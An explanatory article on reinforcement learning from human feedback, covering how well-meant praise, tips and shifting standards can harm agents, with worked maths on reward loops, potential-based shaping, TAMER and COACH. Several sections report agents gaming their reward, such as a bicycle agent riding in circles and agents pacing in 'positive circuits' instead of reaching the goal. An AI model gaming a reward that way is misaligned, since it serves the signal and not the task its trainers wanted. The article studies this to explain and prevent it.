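# How sincere human feedback can harm a learning agent, and how to tell a faulty method from an adversarial trainer

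## What a trainer, an agent and harm mean here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and observing what follows. The agent receives a numerical signal, the environment reward, which is high when it does well. Learning from that signal alone is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to let people help. The helper, a person or a program standing in for one, is the trainer. A trainer can give extra rewards, recommend actions, say which of two attempts was better, or take over the controls. This often works, but sometimes it leaves the agent worse off than it would have been alone, even though the trainer meant well. It is not obvious in such cases whether the trainer, the learning method or the task is to blame.

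Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, found a case of this in Kangaroo, an Atari game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby on the top level. They made the game easier by removing its monkeys and thrown coconuts, and the agent learned near-optimal play by itself. Then they gave it the tip to go up whenever it was on a ladder, which they built in by raising its estimate of how good that move is. The agent began repeatedly climbing down the ladder and back up, which they compare to badly designed reward shaping (adding extra reward to speed up learning).

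The damage they measured was milder than the anecdote suggests. They scored each agent against three rules of good play written by GPT-5, a language model. The agent with no help and the agent with the tip alone both satisfied all three rules, and only the tip combined with reward shaping lowered the score, to two. So the case shows that a well-meant tip can do harm but gives little idea of how much. How the tip is delivered also matters. With a monkey back in the game, the unaided agent satisfied one rule out of four, and advice given in advance left it at one. An agent that could ask an expert about the few situations where it was most uncertain satisfied three, and all four when the expert also named the facts that made the advice apply.

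### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as a running example. In that game, the state is the picture on the screen (or the last few pictures, so that movement shows), the action is one of a fixed set of moves, and the reward is the game score. Points are very rare, so a hint from a person looks attractive.

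A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The action value, Q(s, a), is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. An agent with the correct action values for the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

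It starts without them, so it guesses and corrects. Q-learning, a standard correction rule, does this after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between what the step now seems to be worth and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Sarsa, a similar method, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Both methods require the agent to explore, usually by taking a random action now and then.

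A trainer's influence spreads because the agent updates each estimate using other estimates. Suppose going up from the foot of a ladder is really worth 5, a tip has pushed the estimate to 10, and γ is 0.9. The estimate for the step onto the ladder, which earns nothing itself, then drifts towards 9 when it should be 4.5, the estimate for the step before that drifts towards 8.1, and so on back. The agent's own climbs will bring the estimate of 10 back down unless the program keeps restoring it.

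### What the agent does with a trainer's signal

The simplest signal is a number, say from a "good" and a "bad" button. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, describe two different uses for it. The program can add the trainer's number, Rʰ, to the environment reward, R, so that the agent learns from R′ = R + Rʰ. Praise then raises the value of the praised action and of the steps that led to it. Alternatively, the program can treat the number as a judgment of that one action. It fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), where β is a weight. The agent still learns Q from the environment reward alone.

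An agent can therefore learn different things from the same button press, and the person pressing usually doesn't know which. People also have their own ideas about what the button is for. Najar and Chetouani report experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which trainers who had only a feedback button used it partly to recommend future actions. The learning method treated the presses as feedback on past actions, and the agent learned less well. Its learning improved significantly once the trainers had a separate way to make recommendations.

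Action advice names or labels the actions to take without changing the reward. It can come before training, as the ladder tip did, or during it. Some programs use it to change the action values. For example, the version of Golivand and colleagues' agent that asks for help raises the advised action's value until it is slightly higher than that of every alternative. Others use it to change the policy. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, had an adviser rate squares of a frozen lake from −2 (a hole, say) to +2 (the goal). They attached a degree of uncertainty to each rating and shifted the probabilities of the moves leading to those squares before the agent took its first step. The least intrusive method uses the advice only to choose the next action, and the agent then learns from the result.

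With preference comparisons the trainer watches two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. The agent does not learn from these answers directly. A separate model turns them into a reward function, usually by assuming that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference in their total reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal totals give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. The program looks for the reward function that makes the trainer's actual answers most probable, trains the agent on it, collects new comparisons and repeats. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out the tacit assumption that the fitted function has the same best policy as the true one. A trainer who is sincerely mistaken about which behaviour is better can make this assumption false.

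Finally, the trainer can take control. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) place the human between the agent and the environment, able to change the agent's actions and the states and rewards it receives. In their grid with lava pits, the human blocks a step into the lava, leaves the agent where it was and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent isn't told that a person intervened. This works if the human is right about the lava, but if the human blocks a harmless step, the agent receives the same penalty and has the same reason to avoid that step in future.

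In robotics, a human takeover also produces training data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one system, Sirius, that treats a takeover both as a label for the correct action and as evidence of how much the operator trusts the robot. Another, HIL-SERL, stores the corrective moves in two memories, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience, and learns from both. *OHP-RL* (2026) notes that such interventions can be suboptimal, and that the usual remedy of imitating them only partly also weakens the effect of the good corrections.

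### Who defines the task

In one setting, the environment reward defines the task and the trainer only helps the agent with it. *CueLearner* (2025) notes a practical advantage of this setting, which is that an agent with access to the reward needs less data from people. A second advantage matters more for questions about harm. The agent can, at least in principle, discover that the trainer is wrong, because following bad advice earns less reward.

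In the other setting, human feedback is, in Kaufmann and colleagues' phrase, "the only source of truth about the objective". Most training from human preferences works this way. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced an early and unusually clean example, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent receives no reward from the environment. It fits a model of the trainer's feedback and takes the action for which the model predicts the most approval. It does not add up future approval, on the assumption that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it. People also take time to react. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so the program spread the feedback from each button press over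 the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average, when the strongest automatic methods had learned nothing. After thousands of games, those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Knox and Stone expected the agents' performance to be limited, because a TAMER agent has only the information its trainer supplies. If the trainer is wrong, the agent receives nothing that would reveal the mistake.

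### What counts as harm

Harm here means worse performance than the same agent would have reached without the trainer. Because learning involves chance, measuring harm requires averaging over many training runs with the trainer and many without. Dagenais and David used 30 runs per condition and tuned the settings to favour the agent that learned alone. That agent collected a total reward of 698 over 10,000 attempts. When a fully certain human (one of the paper's authors, who knew the whole map) rated a tenth of the squares, the total was 9,768. The total fell below the baseline in only one condition, to 524, when a scripted trainer (a program that computes its feedback from the known task) rated just the holes and the goal at the highest uncertainty tested. The differences from the unadvised agent at that level of uncertainty were not statistically significant, so this result is at most weak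 evidence of harm.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Knox and Stone compared their human-trained Mountain Car agents with a Sarsa agent that, unlike them, received the environment reward, and they tuned the Sarsa agent in two ways. The average human-trained agent stayed ahead of the version tuned for its first three episodes. Against the version tuned for twenty, it was ahead for five episodes and then about level, and agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse. The baseline here is also a different kind of agent, because a TAMER agent without its trainer has nothing to learn from. Researchers either score the agent with a reward they withhold from it, as Knox and Stone did, or compare it with its own earlier policy.

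How long the damage lasts matters as much as its size:

- Temporary harm disappears during training. The ladder estimate that the agent's own experience wears down would be an example.
- Lasting harm is still there when training ends, though more or different training could remove it.
- Irreversible harm is beyond any later learning. Usually the agent has reached a trap, a state from which good performance can never be recovered. Abel and colleagues' worry about a household robot that damages itself while learning belongs here. In a simulator the same mistake may cost one restart.

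Advice can also help an agent early in training and harm it later. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) tested an agent that stores advice and reuses it in states similar to the one where it was given. With a looser standard of similarity, the agent reused advice more often and performed better early on. Later it kept reusing advice that no longer fitted, which stopped it from converging, so early results alone would have favoured the wrong setting. The test compared settings of the reuse rule with each other, so it shows the reversal more clearly than it shows how large the help or harm was relative to an agent learning alone.

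Even temporary harm matters, because the agent doesn't get back the reward it lost along the way. Regret measures this loss. An experiment by Abel and colleagues shows how large the loss can be, though in their case the trainer was helping to prevent it. In a simple paddle game, a scripted trainer blocked one agent from moving dangerously fast, while another agent had to learn the limit for itself. After 400,000 actions the second agent performed nearly as well as the first, but its total return over the whole period was around five times worse.

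### Intent and effect

A sincere trainer wants the agent to do the task well and reports what he or she believes. An adversarial trainer chooses feedback to make the agent do worse. Because these definitions concern intent and not effect, a sincere trainer can still cause harm. Abel and colleagues assume that the human makes a "good-faith effort to be helpful" and knows, in general terms, how the program will use the responses. Sincere trainers often lack that knowledge. Knox and Stone, for example, told their trainers nothing about the learning algorithm.

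*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) shows how often sincere corrections fail to improve an agent. In the study, 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round, the program switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections so far. In the group where every switch took effect automatically, the new policy was better in 74% of comparisons on the board the person had just corrected, and in 65% across a wider set of boards. Participants who watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had corrected rejected only 42% of the updates that made the agent worse overall, although the instructions had warned them that updates could do damage. The percentages may not carry over to other systems, because choosing among ready-made policies is cruder than real learning,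 but people's difficulty in spotting harmful updates probably does.

Sincere feedback often helps. In *GUIDE* (2024), agents trained by 50 people with no prior training did much better on average than the same kind of agent learning alone. Such an average can still include individual trainers who did harm, as the results from Knox and Stone's five worst trainers suggest.

A trainer can also intend harm without causing any that lasts. Suppose a trainer who wants the agent to fail marks a hole in the frozen lake as a good square. An agent that also learns from the environment reward may fall in a few times, get no reward, and end up playing as well as it would have alone. That trainer is adversarial but has done at most temporary harm. If the lie happens to send the agent into a useful part of the map that it would otherwise have missed, the trainer has actually helped it.

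Scripted trainers fit neither description, since a program has no intentions. Many experiments use them anyway, because people are slow and expensive and a program can make errors of exactly the kind and at the rate the researcher wants. Researchers can learn from such experiments how a given pattern of errors affects an agent, but they need experiments with people to learn whether sincere trainers make errors in that pattern.

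## How rewarding good steps can make an agent repeat them forever

Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal worth 5 points, where the task ends, and the discount factor is 0.95. A trainer wants the agent to reach the goal and gives it 1 point for each step in the right direction, which the agent adds to the environment reward. Going straight to the goal earns 1 for the first step and 6 for the second (the trainer's point plus the 5 for the goal), so it is worth

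1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.7

The agent can also step forward, step back, step forward again and never arrive. It then earns a point on every other step. Two steps of discounting multiply a reward by 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so pacing forever is worth

1 + 0.9025 + 0.9025² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.26

An agent that learns these values correctly will pace. Without the trainer, it would have gone straight to the goal, because that was worth 4.75 and pacing was worth nothing. Now it never reaches the goal, even though the trainer only rewarded steps in the right direction. More training doesn't fix this, because the agent's experience keeps confirming that pacing earns more reward.

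A larger prize at the goal can outbid the loop, but how large depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.95, a goal worth 9 is enough. At 0.99, pacing is worth about 50 and the goal has to be worth about 49. With no discounting at all, the total from pacing grows without limit and no prize is large enough. Punishing the step back is much cheaper. If the trainer takes away 1 point for it, pacing is worth only

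1 − 0.95 + 0.9025 − … = 1 / 1.95 ≈ 0.51

and in this example any penalty above about 0.37 would do. The trainer's mistake, then, was to do nothing when the agent stepped back. A person might well mean that silence as mild disapproval, but for the agent it makes the step back free.

### A bicycle and a ladder

The best-known loop of this kind comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. They reported, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), that the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.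 The researchers were in effect the trainers, and they had fixed the reward in advance, so a trainer's lapse of attention or change of mind can't explain the result.

The kangaroo that climbed down its ladder in order to climb up again seems to have been in a similar loop, although the tip from Golivand and colleagues raised a value estimate rather than adding a reward. Suppose the program holds the estimate for going up at 10, while walking on from the top of the ladder towards the baby is really worth 6. At the top, stepping back onto the ladder looks worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so the agent goes back. Because the estimate never comes down, the agent keeps doing this, much as it would if it were rewarded for every climb.

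The agents' scores, as percentages of GPT-5's rules satisfied, show no damage from the tip by itself:

| Help given | No threats | With a monkey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| Reward shaping | 100% | 25% |
| Tip in advance | 100% | 25% |
| Tip and reward shaping | 67% | 25% |

Golivand and colleagues nevertheless write that the tip made learning significantly worse. The measure may have missed the problem, because a kangaroo stuck on a ladder could still satisfy a rule such as "go up when on a ladder". Game scores would help settle this, but Golivand and colleagues give none for the agents that had the tip in advance. They attribute the one drop they did measure to a conflict between an overly general tip and the shaped reward. The bicycle is a clearer example of the problem.

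### Extra reward that cannot create a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what kind of extra reward is safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. It could be minus the distance to the goal, so that closer states have higher potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

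Whatever potential one chooses, the optimal policy of the original task stays optimal. This property is policy invariance.

To prove it, follow the agent from its starting state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the opening bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) in the next one. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so on down the line. After T steps, all that remains is

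−Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

If the agent goes on forever, the last term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some bound. If the task ends at a goal, the term is zero as long as the goal has potential zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does afterwards. The new action values are therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

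Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best.

In the example, the potentials are −2 at the start, −1 one step from the goal and 0 at the goal. The step forward from the start now earns 0.95 × (−1) + 2 = 1.05, and the step into the goal earns 0 + 1 = 1, so the direct route earns 1.05 + 0.95 × 1 = 2 from the trainer. The step back earns 0.95 × (−2) + 1 = −0.9, so one round of pacing earns 1.05 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.195. Pacing forever earns 0.195 / (1 − 0.95²) = 2, the same as the direct route. The goal's own reward still adds 4.75 to the direct route and nothing to the loop, as it did without the trainer.

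Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward gives this guarantee without further knowledge of the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result, showing that even certain kinds of knowledge about where actions lead still allow no alternative. Other rewards can be harmless in a particular task, as the flat penalty of 1 was above, but someone has to check that task.

A potential is in effect a first guess about how good each state is. Wiewiora (2011) proved that giving an agent potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as leaving them out and adding the potential to its initial value estimates. A Q-learning agent can therefore recover from a bad potential if it explores enough, but it can waste a lot of time first. In the example, standing still at the start earns 0.95 × (−2) + 2 = 0.1 per step. If an agent's estimates all begin at zero and it happens to try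 standing still first, it will prefer standing still until a random move earns it 1.05. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that a potential's usefulness depends on the agent's initial estimates and the environment rewards, and that shifting the whole potential by a constant can make it more useful.

Hardly anyone would give feedback like this unprompted. The trainer would have to give 1.05 for one good step and 1 for the next, subtract 0.9 for a retreat, and give 0.1 for doing nothing. The exact figures matter less than the rule that rewards around any loop must cancel out, apart from a small correction for discounting. A trainer who is judging whether the last action was good has no reason to keep track of that total. Some methods try to spare people this work by learning a potential from ordinary advice.

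### People praise more than they punish

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, collected evidence that real trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. In an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 people did so in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone then added up the feedback from each of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Of these, 45 had given more reward than punishment, and one had given equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

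A surplus of praise doesn't prove that an agent can gain reward by going in a loop, since all the surplus could fall on the way to the goal. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) looked for such loops directly in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. They asked 39 people to help train a school of virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without stepping into the garden. In each of 24 trials, a different dog made a single move, and the trainer responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing to a few treats (+1). The trials covered every possible move, so the researchers could calculate the total reward each trainer would have given for any route. One six-step loop led along the path, back through the garden and onto the path again. Its total reward averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 trainers.

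Asked afterwards, 92% of these people thought that a dog would rather get two scoldings followed by four praises, roughly what it would get from the loop, than nothing at all. So most of them did not assume that dogs care only about the next treat.

The trainers' feedback makes more sense as comments on the dog. Seventeen of them mostly praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 responded to where the dog was, so a dog on the path could earn praise even while walking away from the house. This second kind of feedback is worse for an agent that maximises reward, because the agent could keep earning praise by walking up and down the path. Only one trainer gave feedback that would have suited such an agent.

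In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog appeared to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people had made it profitable. The total was lower partly because people had praised the dog less as it got better, which can cause other problems. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves, so nobody saw a dog start exploiting the loop. Seeing that might have led people to change their approach.

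Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, dealt with this by having people train programs that really learned. Some programs maximised the feedback as a reward, and others interpreted it as a signal. Across all their experiments, people were strongly biased towards using feedback as a signal.

Ho and colleagues describe mathematically what an agent would do if it took feedback that way. It would start with a range of policies that the trainer might have in mind. After each piece of feedback, it would work out how likely that feedback was under each candidate policy π*:

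P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

Here f₀ is the feedback on action a₀ in state s₀, and so on. If the trainer praises a step forward, policies that include that step become more probable. Praising it twenty times makes the agent surer that the step is correct but gives it no reason to go back and repeat it, so the agent does not get stuck in loops that would trap a reward-maximising agent.

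People also seem to expect others to interpret punishment in this way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message. The dog trainers therefore don't seem careless. The 17 who praised correct moves and punished wrong ones gave the right feedback if it is read as comments on single moves, and the damage would come from a learning method that adds the comments up.

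### What happens when the agent looks ahead

The harm from adding up rewards depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 in the example, pacing is worth 5.26 and going to the goal is worth 6.4, so the agent goes to the goal. Above about 0.92, pacing is worth more. Knox and Stone call loops with a net gain "positive circuits", and they expected far-sighted agents to avoid the goal because people give more praise than criticism.

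Knox and Stone first tested this in Mountain Car. They fitted a model to the feedback each of 19 people had given in earlier sessions. A new agent then learned from each model for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car was still in the valley. All 19 agents finished with the worst possible score at a factor of 1, and 18 of 19 did at 0.99. The failing agents generally collected more modelled praise than the agents that reached the top. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with a factor of 1, and each was going round in a circuit.

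The agents also ended up performing worse than they had earlier. With a factor of 1, they performed well for a while and then quickly fell to the worst possible score.

The 19 people had been training short-sighted agents, and they might have treated a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone ran a live experiment in which 42 people trained a simulated robot over the web to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps. Each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors, and the session ended when the agent had found the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not.

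People did adapt. With factors of 0.99 and 1, most of them punished more than they praised, and one person training an agent with a factor of 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key worked. Adapting was often not enough. At the end, the feedback of 35 of the 42 people still contained at least one profitable loop, and this was true even of half of those who had mostly punished. (In an earlier paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone put the share with such loops at 66.7%. In the later article that is the share of people who praised more than they punished, so the direct count of 35 is probably the better figure.)

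A trainer could avoid loops by punishing every step. If reaching the goal is the only way to end the task, the agent will hurry there to stop the punishment. But if the task can also end in failure, failing may be the quickest way out. Knox and Stone later added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was, and in that version a trainer who only punished would teach the agent to head for the pit.

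### Removing the ending, or the foresight

The goal is unattractive because reaching it ends the praise. Knox and Stone therefore changed the task so that an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept receiving reward. In the two-step example, reaching the goal repeatedly is then worth 6.7 / 0.0975, or about 69, while pacing is still worth 10.26.

With 107 new trainers and this one change to the grid task, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99. Trainers could still praise too much, but the loops no longer mattered because reaching the goal no longer cut the agent off from future reward.

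This worked for an agent that knew the grid's layout and recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. That isn't feasible in a large task, and most methods, including Q-learning and Sarsa, mainly update the states near the agent. When Knox and Stone tested an agent that updated this way, it took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, against 93 for the agent that recalculated every square. They suspect that praise was again the cause. All estimates start at zero and most feedback is positive, so the squares the agent has visited have higher estimates than those it hasn't, and it stays among them.

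In the grid with the pit, when reaching the water or the pit ended the task, the agents with local updates succeeded more often than the thorough ones (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone guess that the agents with local updates were worse at finding loops that kept earning reward. If so, the better learning algorithm led to a worse outcome because it was better at maximising a reward that favoured looping over finishing the task.

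The other remedy is to make the agent short-sighted by giving future rewards less weight. Most earlier projects had ended up doing this without commenting on it. Discount factors for ordinary rewards are rarely below 0.9, but most projects that used human rewards had set theirs between 0.7 and 0.9. TAMER set its discount factor to zero, so the agent considers only the immediate reward and has no incentive to go around a loop to collect more later.

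The drawback of short-sighted learning is that the trainer has to teach every step. If the trainer in the two-step example rewarded only the arrival at the goal, a short-sighted agent at the start would learn no preference between stepping forward and stepping back. Knox and Stone took the agents that people had successfully trained in the version of the grid task without an ending, and blocked the best route just before the goal. Of the 19 agents with a factor of 0.99, 9 found another way within 100 steps, compared with one of the 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with a lower factor. The far-sighted agents were also better at reaching the goal from squares off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 did so from every square tested. They may have visited more of those squares in training, which would account for some of the difference. It seems that the short-sighted agents had learned a route,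 while some of the others had learned where the goal was. Knox and Stone still recommend short-sighted learning for current applications, because they don't yet see a way around the problem with local updates.

An agent that also has an environment reward can plan far ahead for that reward while applying the trainer's feedback only to the next action. It does this by picking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a). In the example, with β = 1, an agent one step from the goal goes in, because going in scores 5 + 1 and stepping back scores about 4.5. Praise can't build up around a loop, because the agent doesn't sum praise over future steps. However, a mistaken judgment still pushes the agent towards the wrong action every time it returns to that state.

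## How a trainer's standards shift as the agent improves

Suppose a person is training a virtual dog to walk to a house without stepping on the garden. Walking through the garden is worth 2, going the long way round is worth 5, and taking the direct path is worth 6. The trainer will be pleased to see the dog go the long way round if it usually tramples the garden, but disappointed if it usually takes the direct path.

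The advantage of an action puts numbers on this:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it behaves as it usually does. The detour is worth 5. For the dog that tramples the garden, V is 2, so the detour has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3. For the dog that takes the direct path, V is 6, so the advantage is 5 − 6 = −1. For a dog that already makes the detour every time, V is 5 and the advantage is 0.

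A trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves is teaching sensibly. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) points out that animal trainers learn to do this on purpose. They praise less as a habit forms and praise bigger improvements more. They also reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement, and punish it later.

The problem arises when the learning method assumes a fixed reward. Suppose the agent keeps a running estimate of the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. While it still tramples the garden, the trainer gives +3 for the detour and +4 for the direct path, and the agent rightly settles on the direct path. V then rises to 6, so the trainer stops praising the direct path. If the agent counts silence as zero and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new response,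 the estimate for the direct path falls from 4 to 3.2 and then to 2.56. The estimate for the detour is still 3 because the agent hasn't tried it lately. The agent therefore goes back to the detour, and the trainer sees the dog's behavior get worse for no apparent reason.

A trainer who always compared the dog with a perfect one would not cause this. V would be 6 throughout, the direct path would always earn 0, and every other path would earn less. An agent could even add up this feedback as if it were reward, because no path would total more than 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake for preference comparisons, partly to explain why methods based on a wrong interpretation of people's preferences often work well anyway.

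### The same detour from three different dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's standards shift. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs made a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the person gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant doing nothing.

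Each person watched three walks, which the researchers had scripted. Every dog made the detour on the last walk, so the groups differed only in what they had seen before. These were the responses to the first step of that walk:

| First two walks | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been improving tended to praise the step, while the other two groups tended to criticise it (p < 0.01 for the improving group against each of the others). Tired trainers might give less feedback, but tiredness wouldn't turn criticism into praise, and all the groups had watched the same number of walks.

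The advantage doesn't fully predict these results. The dog that kept making its usual detour got the lowest mean feedback, although it did not differ significantly from the dog that got worse. If feedback followed the advantage, the first dog would have got about 0 and the second the harshest response. Perhaps people were annoyed that the first dog had ignored their earlier criticism, or were also comparing its route with the shortest one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still considers the advantage a better description of such feedback than a reward.

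### A learning rule for moving standards

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method on this idea and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. On average that estimate equals the advantage. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback, f, in its place:

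Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent getting more feedback on actions it chooses more often.

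In the version that MacGlashan and colleagues simulated, with a learning rate of 0.05, if an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, a response of +3 raises the chosen action's probability to about 54%. If the trainer then gives no more feedback, the probability stays there. Under this rule, the dog that lost its good habit when the praise stopped would have kept it.

The rule also still works when the trainer's standard changes. Suppose the trainer's feedback is Q(s, a) − v, where v is any number that is the same for every action in state s. The effects of v cancel out in the average update because the action probabilities always add up to 1. A stricter trainer can therefore make learning noisier without changing its average direction. With this kind of feedback, COACH moves towards a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, though a better policy may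 exist elsewhere.

MacGlashan and colleagues then compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on a small grid, running each combination of method and feedback 99 times. When a program gave the exact advantage as feedback, COACH did best. Q-learning did badly for most of the training, and in 14% of runs it was still doing badly after 100 attempts. TAMER never improved in 29% of runs. When the program instead praised every correct move, Q-learning got stuck in the kind of loop that too much praise creates, while TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the only feedback was the task's own reward, mostly given at the goal, COACH did poorly until the researchers applied each reward to earlier actions too, and even then it learned more slowly than Q-learning.

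COACH performed best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, which the program calculated from the agent's true policy. A person can't see that policy and has to guess it from the agent's behaviour.

They also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and could make TAMER unlearn a behaviour by rewarding that behaviour. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer rewarded staying with many quick button presses, then taught the robot to drive forward. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward. One press was less than TAMER's model predicted for staying, so the estimate for staying dropped below the estimate for driving. Under COACH, any positive feedback would have made staying more likely.

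The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how to vary feedback to suit COACH, so the demonstration doesn't show how well an untrained person would do.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) identifies another weakness in COACH, which is that it ignores the discount factor. In the paper's example, going right earns 10 at once, and going left earns about 14 in total but mostly later. Going left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if it were always 1. This causes errors when a trainer gives one-step rewards or marks actions right or wrong. The paper proves that its variant, E-COACH, which gives less weight to later steps in an attempt, converges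 under both of these kinds of feedback and under advantage feedback. The proofs assume that the trainer applies the chosen scheme consistently, and E-COACH may again reach only a local optimum.

In their test on a 10-by-10 grid, Q-learning appeared to cope well with advantage feedback. They ran each method only ten times and have no proof that Q-learning will always cope. Still, the result suggests that misreading advantage as reward doesn't have to ruin an agent. In some tasks the agent may get enough fresh feedback to correct its old estimates.

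### Ratings after a weak or a strong player

A trainer's standard can also come from watching a different agent. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for contrast effects, in which people judge something more harshly after seeing something better and more kindly after something worse. Earlier researchers had found such effects in the judging of Olympic synchronised swimming and in speed dating.

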